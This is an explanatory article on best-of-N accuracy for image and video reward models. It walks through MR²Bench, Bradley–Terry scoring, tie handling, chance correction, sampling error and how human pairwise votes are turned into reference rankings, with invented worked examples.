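# Best-of-N accuracy for image and video reward models, and why video preferences are harder to judge

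## Reward models and the task of picking the best response

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or compares an AI system's responses to predict which one people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, choose among draft answers and rank competing systems. Early reward models handled only text. Newer ones also judge the output of vision-language models, which take images or video frames along with text and produce text.

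Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which a reward model, given N candidate responses, picks the one that people ranked first. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced two benchmarks, MR²Bench-Image and MR²Bench-Video, that apply this test with four candidates per prompt, so random guessing would score 25%. The highest reported score is about 87% on images, from OpenAI's GPT-5, and about 52% on video, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Part of that gap may come from video itself, which spreads the evidence over time, and part may come from the benchmarks, whose human labels and candidate answers were produced differently.

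GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are general-purpose models that the researchers prompted to compare answers, not reward models in the narrow sense. The broader term "judge" covers any model used to compare responses, whether or not its developers trained it for that job.

### Training data and uses

Reward models learn from preference data, which consists of prompts, two or more responses to each, and a record of which response is better. Usually there are two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) call this the canonical form in *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for text-only reward models. They say the labels can come from people, a known correct answer or another language model.

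"Human preference" only loosely describes what many reward models have learned. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for text, images and video. For part of its training data, no person compared two answers. Instead, the researchers took the chosen responses from an existing training set, generated several alternatives with their own model, and used GPT-4o to select alternatives that were worse than the chosen response. For mathematics and instruction following, a program checked the answers. They also dropped pairs in which the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one, because a reward model can otherwise learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

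Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, labeled 35,000 video pairs without annotators. A response counts as chosen if its final answer matches the known one and as rejected if it does not. This is cheap, whereas human labels for video are expensive. But a model trained this way learns to detect correctness, and people also prefer some correct answers to others. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), an image benchmark, separates correctness from preference. Some of its pairs contain a correct answer and an incorrect one, while others contain a preferred answer and a less preferred one when both are right or both are wrong.

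The simplest use of a trained reward model is to choose among several responses. A system generates them, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning depends more heavily on the reward model. The model's score stands in for a person's reaction, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring responses more likely. Zang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, and kept the trained system close to its starting point for stability. Yang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, four in their case, and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. Some tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, need no reward model at this stage because a rule can check the answer. In *VideoRewardBench*, Zhang,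 Zhao and colleagues (2025) point to open-ended questions and safety as areas without such a rule.

Judges also evaluate finished systems, at far lower cost than a panel of people. Yang and colleagues used a GPT-4 judge to measure how much their training had improved open-ended answers. But Zang and colleagues warn that judges of open-ended visual questions can score overly long responses too highly.

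### Kinds of judge

A discriminative reward model gives each response a numerical score. To make one, developers take an existing vision-language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a scoring layer. In Zang and colleagues' model, the scoring layer averages the network's internal representations of all the tokens (words, fragments of words, or pieces of the image) and converts the average into a single score. They trained only the language model and the scoring layer, leaving the component that processes images and video frames unchanged.

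A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often after writing out its reasoning. Any capable vision-language model can do this with a suitable prompt, and some developers train models specially for it. R1-Reward, for example, writes an analysis of two answers and then names the better one. Semi-scalar reward models, such as MM-RLHF-Reward, fall between the scalar and generative designs. They write a critique of a response and then predict a score from the prompt, the response and the critique.

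A reward model that outputs only a score is fast but doesn't explain its judgment. One that writes out a verdict gives a person something to check, but generating the text takes time, and longer prompts take more. Writing a critique before each score doubles the number of times the model must run.

Judges also differ in how many responses they evaluate at once. Wei and colleagues distinguish pointwise models, which score one response at a time, from pairwise models, which compare candidates with each other. Most discriminative models are pointwise and most generative judges are pairwise, but Yang and colleagues built a discriminative model that scores all four candidates together. Pairwise judges can have position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. Pointwise models avoid this bias because they receive only one candidate at a time.

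### The Bradley–Terry model

Preference data records which of two responses won. A discriminative reward model has to produce a number for each response separately. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

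$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose a reward model scores one response 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, which means the model predicts that the first response would win 73% of the time. In training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people chose. Here the penalty is 0.31 if they chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones.

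The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. A score of 2.0 therefore has no absolute meaning, and training does not make it comparable with a 2.0 on another prompt. Zang and colleagues found that average scores varied by type of task. This variation does not affect picking the best of several answers to a single question.

The formula also assumes that all responses to a prompt lie on one scale, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. Human judgments pooled from many people sometimes form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

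### Best-of-N sampling and best-of-N accuracy

Two different things share the name "best-of-N". Best-of-N sampling is a procedure for getting better answers out of a system. The system generates N responses to a prompt, with some randomness so that they differ, and the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$. The user then receives response number

$$j^* = \arg\max_{j \in \{1, \dots, N\}} r_j$$

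that is, whichever response has the highest score. The system itself does not change. Malik and colleagues, for instance, drew 16 responses to each prompt from one language model and kept the top-scoring one.

Best-of-N accuracy measures how well a reward model judges candidate responses. Unlike best-of-N selection, which gives a user the chosen response, it produces a percentage and requires a reference ranking of the candidates. This ranking is derived from human judgments, and the benchmark treats it as correct.

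In best-of-N sampling, the candidates usually come from a single system and may closely resemble one another. MR²Bench instead draws four responses for each question from a pool of 8 systems for image questions and 19 for video questions. High accuracy on the benchmark is a reason to expect a reward model to choose well in practice, but it does not measure its performance there directly.

### Two meanings of "video preference"

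Papers use the terms "video preference" and "video reward modelling" for two different tasks. The candidates being judged may be text responses to a video and a question, or videos that AI systems generated from a text prompt. A paper's title often doesn't make clear which task it covers.

When the candidates are text answers about a video, the judge mainly has to check whether each answer is true to that one video. When the candidates are generated videos, the judge must process every one of them, and there may be nothing to check them against except the wording of the request. The benchmark in *MJ-Video* (2025) assesses generated videos on 28 criteria grouped under five headings, including alignment with the instruction, coherence and safety.

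Some reward models cover both tasks, and their developers test each one separately. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) uses one set of benchmarks for answers about images and videos and another for generated images and videos. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses ShareGPTVideo, which has preference data on text about videos, and VideoGen-RewardBench, which has 26,500 human-labeled pairs of videos. Wei and colleagues say that most earlier work on video preferences concerned generation and that large, good datasets for text answers remain scarce. MR²Bench-Video covers only text answers.

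### From pairs to four candidates

Most benchmarks for reward models have used pairs of responses, because the training data comes in pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses at a time. Pairs are also easy to label. A person can say which of two answers is better without ranking a whole list, and when a question has a known answer, researchers can pair a correct response and an incorrect one with little or no human work.

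Yasunaga and colleagues assembled 5,211 such pairs for images. Their test shuffles the two responses and counts how often the judge identifies the better one. Zhang and colleagues did the same for video with 1,563 pairs. About a quarter of the video pairs needed no annotators because their questions were short multiple-choice or yes/no items with a known answer.

In practice, a reward model is rarely used on just two responses. Best-of-N sampling may involve 16, and GRPO uses a group. Selection depends on identifying the best response, and a judge can order most pairs correctly and still pick the wrong one. For text, Malik and colleagues moved to four candidates, one correct and three incorrect in most of their test. This lowered the score of a random guess from 50% to 25%, leaving more room to tell judges apart.

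Yang and colleagues applied the four-way format to images and video. They report that earlier multimodal reward benchmarks used only pairs of responses. In their benchmark, people ranked all the candidates instead of marking one as right and the rest as wrong, so the best response may be only slightly better than the second.

### An example with four answers

An invented item in the style of MR²Bench-Video shows what the judge has to do. In a 40-second video, a man makes tea in a kitchen. He puts a tea bag in a cup at 5 seconds. At 18 seconds his elbow knocks a spoon off the counter. The spoon is out of view within half a second, and he leaves it on the floor. He pours in hot water at 25 seconds and adds milk at 34. The question is "What happens after the man puts the tea bag in the cup?"

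| Answer | Text | Human rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | He pours hot water into the cup and then adds milk. | 2 |
| B | He knocks a spoon off the counter, pours hot water into the cup and then adds milk. | 1 |
| C | He knocks a spoon off the counter, adds milk to the cup and then pours in hot water. | 3 |
| D | He grinds some coffee beans and pours himself a cup of coffee. | 4 |

B is complete and in the right order. A contains no error but leaves out the spoon. C has the right events but reverses the order of the milk and water, and D describes things that never happen. The human ranking in MR²Bench-Video comes from pairwise comparisons. Annotators watch the video, read the question and two responses side by side, and choose the better response or declare a tie.

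Suppose a discriminative reward model gives A a score of 1.4, B 1.1, C 0.2 and D −2.0. It ranks the coffee answer (D) last by a wide margin and the reversed answer (C) third. A and B score close together, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns their scores into a 43% chance that a person would prefer B. The item still counts as a miss on best-of-4 accuracy because the model's top choice is A rather than B. In best-of-N sampling with the same scores, the user would receive answer A, which is true but leaves out the spoon.

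## What best-of-4 accuracy measures

Best-of-4 accuracy counts each question as a hit or a miss based only on the judge's top choice. The gaps between scores and the order of the other three candidates don't affect the result. This keeps the calculation simple, but two judges with the same 50% accuracy can differ a good deal. What counts as good accuracy also depends on the number of candidates and how closely matched they are.

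### Hits, misses and ties

Suppose a benchmark has $M$ questions with $N$ candidates each. Write $r_{ij}$ for the judge's score for candidate $j$ on question $i$, and $b_i$ for the candidate that people ranked first. Best-of-N accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{j} r_{ij} = b_i\right]$$

where the term after the summation sign equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. To get scores from generative judges, Yang and colleagues had them compare all six pairs of candidates, and took the number of comparisons that each candidate won as its score.

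The table below applies the formula to four invented questions, including the tea video from the previous section. Each row lists the judge's scores in the order of the human ranking, best first, so the judge gets a hit when the first score is the highest.

| Question | Score for human 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Boats | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 1 |
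| Sign | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

The total is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. The judge nearly got the tea question right but scores zero on it, just as it would have for choosing the coffee answer. On the sign question, it gets full credit even though it ranked the other three candidates in reverse order.

The dog question ends in a tie for first place. If a coin toss settled the tie, the judge would get half credit on average. Malik and colleagues follow this rule when they ask generative judges to rate each response from 1 to 10. A two-way tie earns 0.5, a three-way tie 0.33 and a four-way tie 0.25. They needed a rule because the judges often gave several responses the same rating.

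Win counts produce ties too. If a judge decided all six comparisons by coin toss, two or more candidates would share first place half the time. A competent judge is more consistent, but some ties will remain, and Yang and colleagues don't say how they break them. The tie-breaking rule can affect the reported accuracy. Many functions for finding a maximum return the first of several equal values. With such a function, if the benchmark always listed the best candidate first, a judge that gave every candidate the same score would reach 100%, compared with 25% under fractional credit.

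### Chance level

Random guessing scores $1/N$ on average, so the 25% for four candidates falls to about 6% with 16. Rescaling the score puts chance at 0 and perfection at 1:

$$\text{chance-corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

If a judge can identify the best answer on some questions and guesses at random on the rest, the corrected score is the share of questions on which it can identify the best answer. The best published scores, about 87% on images and 52% on video, become about 83% and 36% after correction. On this reading, the video judge identifies the best answer on about 36% of questions, and correct guesses add the other 16 points.

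The correction for guessing doesn't make tests with different numbers of candidates equally hard. Yang and colleagues' own reward model, built on the 4-billion-parameter vision-language model Molmo2-4B, orders 77.4% of pairs correctly on MR²Bench-Video and picks the best of four 50.7% of the time. After correction, the figures are 55% and 34%. A gap remains because the model must score the best candidate above three others instead of one.

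### One correct answer or one preferred answer

Text benchmarks used more than two candidates before image and video benchmarks did. Malik and colleagues list RewardMATH, RMB and the correctness half of PPE as earlier examples. REWARDBENCH 2, their own benchmark, uses one correct response and three incorrect ones. They say the lower chance level makes scores more trustworthy on hard material, where a weak reward model's results might otherwise be indistinguishable from guessing. On their test of precise instructions, several leading reward models score between 35% and 45%.

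An incorrect response in REWARDBENCH 2 may have only a small fault, but a checkable one. For example, one prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics" and requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. The rejected responses explain the word well but leave out some of the emojis. A program checks for the emojis, and all four responses come from the same language model so that they are similar in general quality. Malik and colleagues chose correctness over preference because they considered preferences too subjective to be a target.

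MR²Bench does not separate correct answers from wrong ones this way, so all four answers may be correct, or all four wrong. The image benchmark draws its four candidates at random from a human ranking of eight, and the best two are adjacent in the full ranking in half of all possible draws. If the best two are equally good and the ranking orders them arbitrarily, even a flawless judge will match it only half the time. If this happened on 20% of questions, the highest expected score would be 90%.

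Malik and colleagues deal with equally good answers separately, in a part of their benchmark called Ties. It has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several correct and incorrect answers. The Ties score depends on whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

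Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.0, violet 2.0 and brown 1.5. It passes the accuracy test because all three rainbow colours score above brown. But violet beats brown by only 0.5, while red beats violet by 3.0, so the gap among right answers is much larger than the gap between right and wrong. In reinforcement learning, those scores would push a system toward always answering "red". In Malik and colleagues' results, the reward model with the highest REWARDBENCH 2 average (84.1%) scores 81.2% on Ties, while another with an average of 80.5% scores 90.6% on Ties. MR²Bench has no equivalent of the Ties score.

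### Pairwise accuracy, Kendall's tau and Acc+

Four candidates form six pairs, three of which include the best candidate. Best-of-4 accuracy counts a hit when the judge orders those three correctly, regardless of the other three. Pairwise accuracy weights all six equally. In the invented example, the judge orders five of the six pairs correctly on tea but misses, while on the sign question it orders only three correctly and scores a hit. A judge that always swapped the top two candidates and made no other mistake would have 83% pairwise accuracy and 0% best-of-4 accuracy. A judge that always found the best candidate but reversed the rest would have 50% pairwise accuracy and 100% best-of-4 accuracy.

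Kendall's tau is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then with no ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement, and random orders average 0. The tea question gives $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67, and the sign question gives 0. When there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so it adds no information. Yang and colleagues' reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 77.4%, which implies a tau of 0.548, close to the 0.550 they report.

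Acc+ is much stricter than best-of-4 accuracy. It comes from MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a benchmark sampled from the human-annotated preference dataset in *MM-RLHF* (2025). *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines Acc+ as the share of prompts on which the judge orders every pair of responses correctly, and uses it to test how well judges handle weak preferences. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, so a random ordering would succeed about 4% of the time. Every success on Acc+ is also a success on best-of-4 accuracy, but not the reverse. Of the four invented questions, only the boats question passes Acc+.

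Two judges can have the same pairwise accuracy but different Acc+ scores if one judge's errors fall on fewer prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' results, IXC-2.5-Reward (Zang and colleagues' discriminative model) and the generative judge UnifiedReward-Think both get 71.18% of pairs right, but their Acc+ scores are 50.00% and 39.13%. Nearly all published Acc+ scores on this benchmark are multiples of 1/46, which implies that it has 46 prompts, so the 11-point gap amounts to a difference of only five prompts.

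*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared designs for the scoring layer of a reward model. One design had higher pairwise accuracy than another (90.0% versus 88.2%) but lower Acc+ (71.7% versus 73.9%). These differences amount to three pairs and one prompt, so the benchmark is too small to settle which design is better.

### Predicting best-of-4 from pairwise accuracy

Under simple assumptions, a judge that gets three-quarters of pairs right will find the best of four half the time, so the lower score does not by itself indicate a worse judge. The calculation uses a choice rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options.

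Give the best candidate a weight of $w$ and each of its three rivals a weight of 1. In a comparison with one rival, the best candidate wins with probability $p = w/(w+1)$, and so $w = p/(1-p)$. Against all three rivals together, it wins with probability

$$\frac{w}{w+3} = \frac{p}{3-2p}$$

With $N$ candidates, the predicted best-of-$N$ accuracy is $p/(p + (N-1)(1-p))$, where $p$ is the pairwise accuracy. A pairwise accuracy of 75% gives 50% with four candidates and about 17% with 16.

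A cruder estimate treats the three comparisons as independent, so that the best candidate wins all of them with probability $p^3$.

| Chance that the best beats one rival ($p$) | Best of 4 by Luce's rule | Best of 4 with independent errors ($p^3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 60% | 33% | 22% |
| 75% | 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 75% | 73% |
| 95% | 86% | 86% |

The two estimates are close for strong judges and differ more for weak ones. At $p$ = 50%, $p^3$ is 12.5%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. Independence is a poor assumption for a judge that gives each candidate a single score, because the best candidate's score is used in all three comparisons. If the judge overrates that candidate, it is more likely to win all three.

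Luce's rule assumes that a judge's errors on different candidates are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution. These assumptions come from an economic model of choice that has the same form as the rule and that *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adapts for reward models. In that model, a person's liking for each response is the sum of a fixed value and a random error, and the person chooses the response with the highest sum.

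The short formula also assumes that the three rivals are equally good and that every question is equally hard. If difficulty varies, the same average $p$ produces a higher best-of-4 score. For example, if $p$ is 100% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, the average is 75%, but best-of-4 accuracy is 62.5% instead of the 50% the formula gives.

Yang and colleagues report best-of-4 accuracy, pairwise accuracy and tau for fifteen judges on MR²Bench-Video. The table compares the formula with the reported results for six of them. The "predicted" column uses the reported pairwise accuracy as $p$. This is an approximation, because pairwise accuracy also covers pairs without the best candidate. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 are families of general vision-language models, and the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

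| Judge | Best-of-4 | Predicted | Pairwise | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' model (Molmo2-4B) | 50.7% | 53.3% | 77.4% | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.9% | 53.9% | 77.8% | 0.592 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 48.7% | 48.7% | 74.0% | 0.491 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.7% | 53.0% | 77.2% | 0.563 |
| R1-Reward | 44.8% | 41.9% | 68.4% | 0.496 |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.4% | 45.7% | 71.6% | 0.466 |

The formula comes within about five points for all fifteen judges, so most of the gap between getting 77% of pairs right and 50% of questions right is arithmetic. But its prediction is too high for thirteen of the fifteen, which suggests that the judges do worse at the top of the ranking than their overall pairwise accuracy implies. One possible reason is that some questions have two good answers close together and two much worse ones. A judge that always ranked both good answers above both poor ones, but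 guessed within each pair, would get 83% of pairs right and pick the best answer 50% of the time, while the formula predicts 62.5%. Errors in the human ranking of the top two answers would have a similar effect. The published totals are not detailed enough to tell these explanations apart.

The measure also affects which judge scores best. Yang and colleagues' model leads on best-of-4 accuracy, while Qwen3-VL-32B leads on the other two measures. IXC-2.5-Reward is one point ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B at finding the best answer but three points behind it at ordering pairs. Finding the best answer matters more for best-of-N sampling, but a one-point lead is too small to base a choice on.

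R1-Reward's reported tau of 0.496 is well above the 0.37 implied by its pairwise accuracy of 68.4%. Ties in its win counts are a likely cause. If Yang and colleagues counted tied pairs as errors in pairwise accuracy but used a version of tau that adjusts for ties, then ties in roughly one pair in ten would be enough to produce both figures. They don't state which version they used, so the tau column is an unreliable basis for comparing generative judges with discriminative ones.

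### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions that its builders might have included, and a different sample would have given a different score. For an accuracy of $a$ on $M$ questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{M}}$$

MR²Bench-Video has 495 questions, so a score of 50.7% has a margin of error of about ±4.4 points. MR²Bench-Image has 240 questions, so the 62.5% scored by Yang and colleagues' model has a margin of about ±6 points. The image questions are split into three categories of 80, so a score near 56% in one category has a margin of about ±11 points. Yang and colleagues report no margins of error.

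Comparing two judges on the same questions is more precise than these figures suggest. Both judges will find some questions easy and others hard, and only the questions on which one scores a hit and the other a miss affect the difference between their scores. If $d$ is the share of such questions and the two scores are close, the margin for the difference is about $\pm 1.96\sqrt{d/M}$. With $d$ at 20% on the video benchmark, the margin is ±3.9 points, compared with ±6.2 if each judge had answered a separate set of 495 questions.

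Calculating $d$ requires the results for individual questions, which the published totals don't provide. Sometimes the totals are enough to show that a gap could be due to chance. The 0.8-point gap between Yang and colleagues' model and Qwen3-VL-32B is four questions (251 correct against 247). Even if the two judges' results differed only on those four questions, two equally good judges would split them four to nothing one time in eight. With $d$ at 20%, reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 7,700 questions.

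Small differences can also come from how researchers run or record a test. For InternVL3-78B, Yang and colleagues report a best-of-4 video score of 47.7% in one table and 49.5% in another, a difference of nine questions.

### The size of a mistake

Best-of-4 accuracy counts all wrong picks equally. Suppose people rated the four tea answers 9, 8, 4 and 0 out of 10. One judge picks the best answer half the time and the second-best the other half. Another picks the best half the time and the coffee answer, rated 0, the other half. Both have 50% best-of-4 accuracy, but the first judge's picks have an average rating of 8.5 and the second's 4.5.

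*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the work behind PPE, uses a measure that accounts for this. A reward model chooses from a set of $K$ responses, with $K$ as high as 32. The measure is the average true score of the chosen responses, plotted against $K$ and compared with the score of the best response in each set. The true score is 1 or 0, so if three of four responses are correct, choosing any of those three earns a score of 1. The same method would work with finer ratings, but MR²Bench ranks responses without rating them, so it can show that A came second to B but not how far behind A was.

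The order below first place matters little in best-of-N sampling because the user sees only the top-ranked response. Group relative policy optimization, however, uses the reward model's score for every response in the group. On the sign question, it would reinforce the worst response almost as much as the best and discourage the second-best most strongly, even though best-of-4 accuracy would count the judge's choice as correct.

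A hit also doesn't mean the chosen answer is good. MR²Bench has no option to reject all four candidates, so if all of them are wrong, one still comes first in the human ranking, and choosing it earns full credit. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* addresses this problem in training by letting annotators reject every candidate. Its reward model scores each response relative to a threshold of acceptability that can vary with the prompt. The threshold is set at zero, so a negative score means the response is unacceptable.

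## How the correct rankings are made from human judgments

A judge's score on MR²Bench depends on both its own judgment and the quality of the reference ranking. Yang and colleagues had annotators rank the image answers directly, but for video they used an algorithm to turn crowdworkers' votes on pairs into a ranking.

### Ranking eight answers about an image

The image prompts come from the AI2 Playground, a website where people try out vision-language models. Yang and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, Molmo-7B, and condensed each user's question and its context into one prompt. They used a conversation only if its user had consented and had kept it for at least a month. This gave them 240 prompts with images, 80 each for visual question answering, safety and visual reasoning.

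Eight systems answered every prompt. Four were commercial (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four were open models, including two from 2023, Qwen-7B and LLaVA-7B. Annotators then ranked the eight answers from best to worst. Each ranking gives a preference for all 28 pairs of answers, and those preferences can't form a cycle. Ties aren't allowed, so an annotator who finds two answers equally good still has to put one above the other. Yang and colleagues don't say how many people ranked each prompt or how often they agreed.

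The best-of-4 test uses four of the eight answers, so the annotators' overall favourite is in half of the 70 possible draws. In the other half, the "best" answer is one they ranked second (29% of all draws), third (14%) or lower (7%).

### Voting on pairs of answers about a video

The video benchmark began with 497 questions about 489 videos from YouTube and Vimeo. The questions cover the order of events, actions and visual details. Nineteen systems answered them, and 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 comparisons between two answers, or about 551 for each pair of systems. They could declare a tie. Yang and colleagues later dropped two questions without giving a reason, which left 495.

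Yang and colleagues took these votes from a larger project to rank systems, described in *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Molmo2* used 450 questions selected from those annotators submitted, favouring open-ended questions over straightforward ones, and 51 videos for the systems to caption. Each pair of systems received one rating per question or caption, which makes 501 ratings per pair and over 105,000 in total. Clark, Zhang and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model to give each of the 21 systems an overall rating. Their totals differ somewhat from those of MR²Bench-Video, and Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

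Ranking answers to a single question takes more votes per question than ranking systems does. The published totals for MR²Bench-Video give the following arithmetic:

- Nineteen systems form 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs.
- 94,000 judgments over 497 questions is about 189 per question.
- 189 judgments over 171 pairs is about 1.1 votes per pair on each question.

Researchers can pool 551 votes to estimate whether one system generally beats another, with a margin of error of about ±4 points. But they usually have only one crowdworker's vote on which system gave the better output for a particular prompt. If that crowdworker looked away when the spoon fell in the tea video, there is probably no second vote to correct the mistake.

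Each answer is compared with 18 others, so about 20 votes affect its rank. An answer that loses one comparison by mistake and wins the other 17 should still finish near the top. The order of two good answers is less certain, because both will beat most of the weaker ones and the vote between them may decide which comes first.

### Turning votes into an order

Votes on pairs can contradict one another. Suppose three crowdworkers each compare a different pair of answers about the tea video. The first prefers B (the complete answer) to A (which omits the spoon). The second prefers A to C (which reverses the milk and the water). The third overlooks the reversal and prefers C to B, so no ranking of the three answers fits all three votes.

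Yang and colleagues resolved such cycles with Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising, a four-step method from Hu, Zhang and colleagues' *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024).

Each annotator's votes on a question become a graph, with a point for each answer and an arrow from the preferred answer to the other one. The three votes above give the arrows B→A, A→C and C→B.

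**Merge them.** The method adds up the votes behind each arrow. If $w_i(u,v)$ is the weight of annotator $i$'s arrow from answer $u$ to answer $v$, the merged weight is

$$w(u,v) = \sum_i w_i(u,v)$$

**Remove the cycles.** Any order of the answers leaves some arrows pointing backward, from a lower-placed answer to a higher-placed one. Deleting those arrows removes every cycle. The ideal order is the one that deletes the least total weight, but 19 answers have about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ possible orders, and no known method finds the ideal one quickly for large graphs. Hu and colleagues therefore use a greedy shortcut from 1993, which fills the places one at a time:

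1. If an answer beats none of those still unplaced, it goes in the lowest free place.
2. If an answer loses to none of those still unplaced, it goes in the highest free place.
3. If neither rule applies, the answer with the largest surplus of wins over losses goes in the highest free place.

**Sort.** The remaining arrows all point the same way, and the method reads the ranking from them.

Suppose more people vote, and the merged graph has three votes for B over A, two for A over C, and one for C over B.

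| Answer | Votes won | Votes lost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Every answer has both a win and a loss, so the third rule applies and puts B first. Of the two left, C does not beat A, so C goes last and A goes second. Only the C→B arrow points backward in this order, so the method deletes that one vote out of the six and returns B, A, C.

With only one vote per pair, all three answers have a surplus of zero. Deleting C→B puts B first, deleting B→A puts A first, and deleting A→C puts C first. Each deletion discards one vote, so the votes give no reason to prefer one deletion to another. The program still returns a ranking, but the top answer depends on how the program breaks ties.

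Counting arrows instead of votes would create the same tie in the six-vote example, because each answer has one arrow in and one arrow out. Hu and colleagues define the goal by total weight, but the algorithm in their appendix counts arrows. Yang and colleagues don't say which version they used.

### Mistakes that cause no cycle

Removing cycles corrects only some mistakes. Suppose the true order of three answers is B, A, C, each pair gets one vote, and each vote independently has an 80% chance of being right.

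| Result of the three votes | Chance |
|---|---|
| No cycle, with B first | 64% |
| No cycle, with A or C first | 20% |
| A cycle | 16% |

In the second row, at least one vote is wrong, but the votes are consistent with each other, so the method keeps them all. In the third row, it has to delete a vote, and choosing one arbitrarily puts B first a third of the time. Overall, B comes first in 69% of cases. The 16 other answers in the real data would add evidence, but two close answers at the top could still be ranked in the wrong order without causing a contradiction.

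### Evidence for the method

Hu and colleagues tested the method on language models acting as evaluators, not on human annotators. In one experiment, a large model wrote ten answers to each question from five text benchmarks, including coding and mathematics. Three smaller models compared the answers in pairs, and the method used their votes to select one answer.

| How the answer was selected | Average score on the five benchmarks |
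|---|---|
| At random | 51.3% |
| Best of the three small evaluators alone | 52.7% |
| Three evaluators merged, cycles left in | 54.9% |
| Three evaluators merged, cycles removed | 56.1% |

Merging the votes of three evaluators added about two points to the best single evaluator's result, and removing cycles added another point. MR²Bench-Video can gain little from merging because most of its pairs have only one vote. An average crowdworker made about 84 comparisons across the whole project, while each of Hu and colleagues' evaluators judged 45 pairs for every question.

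Using a version of the method that picks the most informative pairs, Hu and colleagues compared only half of the pairs and scored 54.9%, which preserved about three-quarters of the full gain over random selection. However, all three evaluators still voted on each of those pairs.

They also prove that the method recovers the true order with high probability if there are enough graphs. Let $N$ be the number of complete sets of votes, and let each vote be wrong with probability $0.5 - \epsilon$. For a full ranking of $n$ answers, their result gives

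$$P(\text{failure}) \le n(n-1)\,e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$$

With 19 answers and votes that are wrong 20% of the time, guaranteeing a failure rate below 5% takes 197 complete sets. This bound is cautious, so far fewer sets may be enough in practice, but it guarantees nothing at 1.1 votes per pair. The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds the ideal order, which the greedy shortcut may not do.

### Deleted votes and differences of taste

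Across all questions, Yang and colleagues had 57,998 arrows after merging. Removing cycles left 45,036, so this step deleted 12,962 arrows, or 22%.

They attribute the cycles to disagreements among annotators. A disagreement may come from a mistake, but cycles can also form when no annotator makes a mistake. In this invented example, three crowdworkers consider different qualities when they compare answers P, Q and R.

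| Crowdworker | Main concern | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Accuracy | P | Q | R |
| Ben | Clarity | Q | R | P |
| Chloe | Detail | R | P | Q |

If Ana prefers P to Q, Ben prefers Q to R, and Chloe prefers R to P, their votes form a cycle. Asking all three about every pair might not help, because each of these preferences could still win two to one. Deleting one vote produces a usable order, but overrules someone whose preferences were consistent.

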